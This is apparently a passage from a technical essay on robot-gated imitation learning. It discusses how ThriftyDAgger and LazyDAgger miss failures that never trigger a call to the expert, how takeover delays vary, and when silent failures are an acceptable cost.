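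The ThriftyDAgger experiments contain failures of this kind. On block stacking, LazyDAgger called the expert 85 times during training, and 65 of these calls came in the 36 successful episodes. That leaves 20 calls for the 39 failed episodes, so at least 19 of them had no calls. ThriftyDAgger failed in only nine episodes, but at least four of those also had no calls. Averages over successful episodes leave these failures out, and in a count of interventions the missing calls look like a reduced workload for the expert.

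Side tasks can slow the response to an alert. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* adds that moving between several activities can interfere with both watching the road and responding quickly. The main benefit of robot gating is that the expert can do other work, but that work partly undermines the expert's readiness to help. Designers will underestimate switching latency if they measure it with an expert who is already watching.

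The length of the delay is also hard to predict. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean delay of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds found in the wider literature. They conclude that no single takeover time applies to all situations.

Having people watch the robots is only a partial remedy. In the card-game study, participants who watched three robots under HG-DAgger got fewer tasks completed than those who waited for ThriftyDAgger to request help. A robot-gated system can instead add checks that don't depend on its main score, such as a time limit for each run, a separate measure of progress or occasional random requests, though each of these takes some of the expert's time.

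Whether the remaining silent failures are acceptable depends on their consequences. Suppose that watching 100 runs takes an expert 100 minutes, while responding to the robot's requests for help takes 30 but results in two more failures. The robot-gated rule saves time overall if each of those failures takes less than 35 minutes to fix. That is likely if the robot has dropped a ring, but not if it has damaged itself, and the calculation does not apply if the failure could injure someone.
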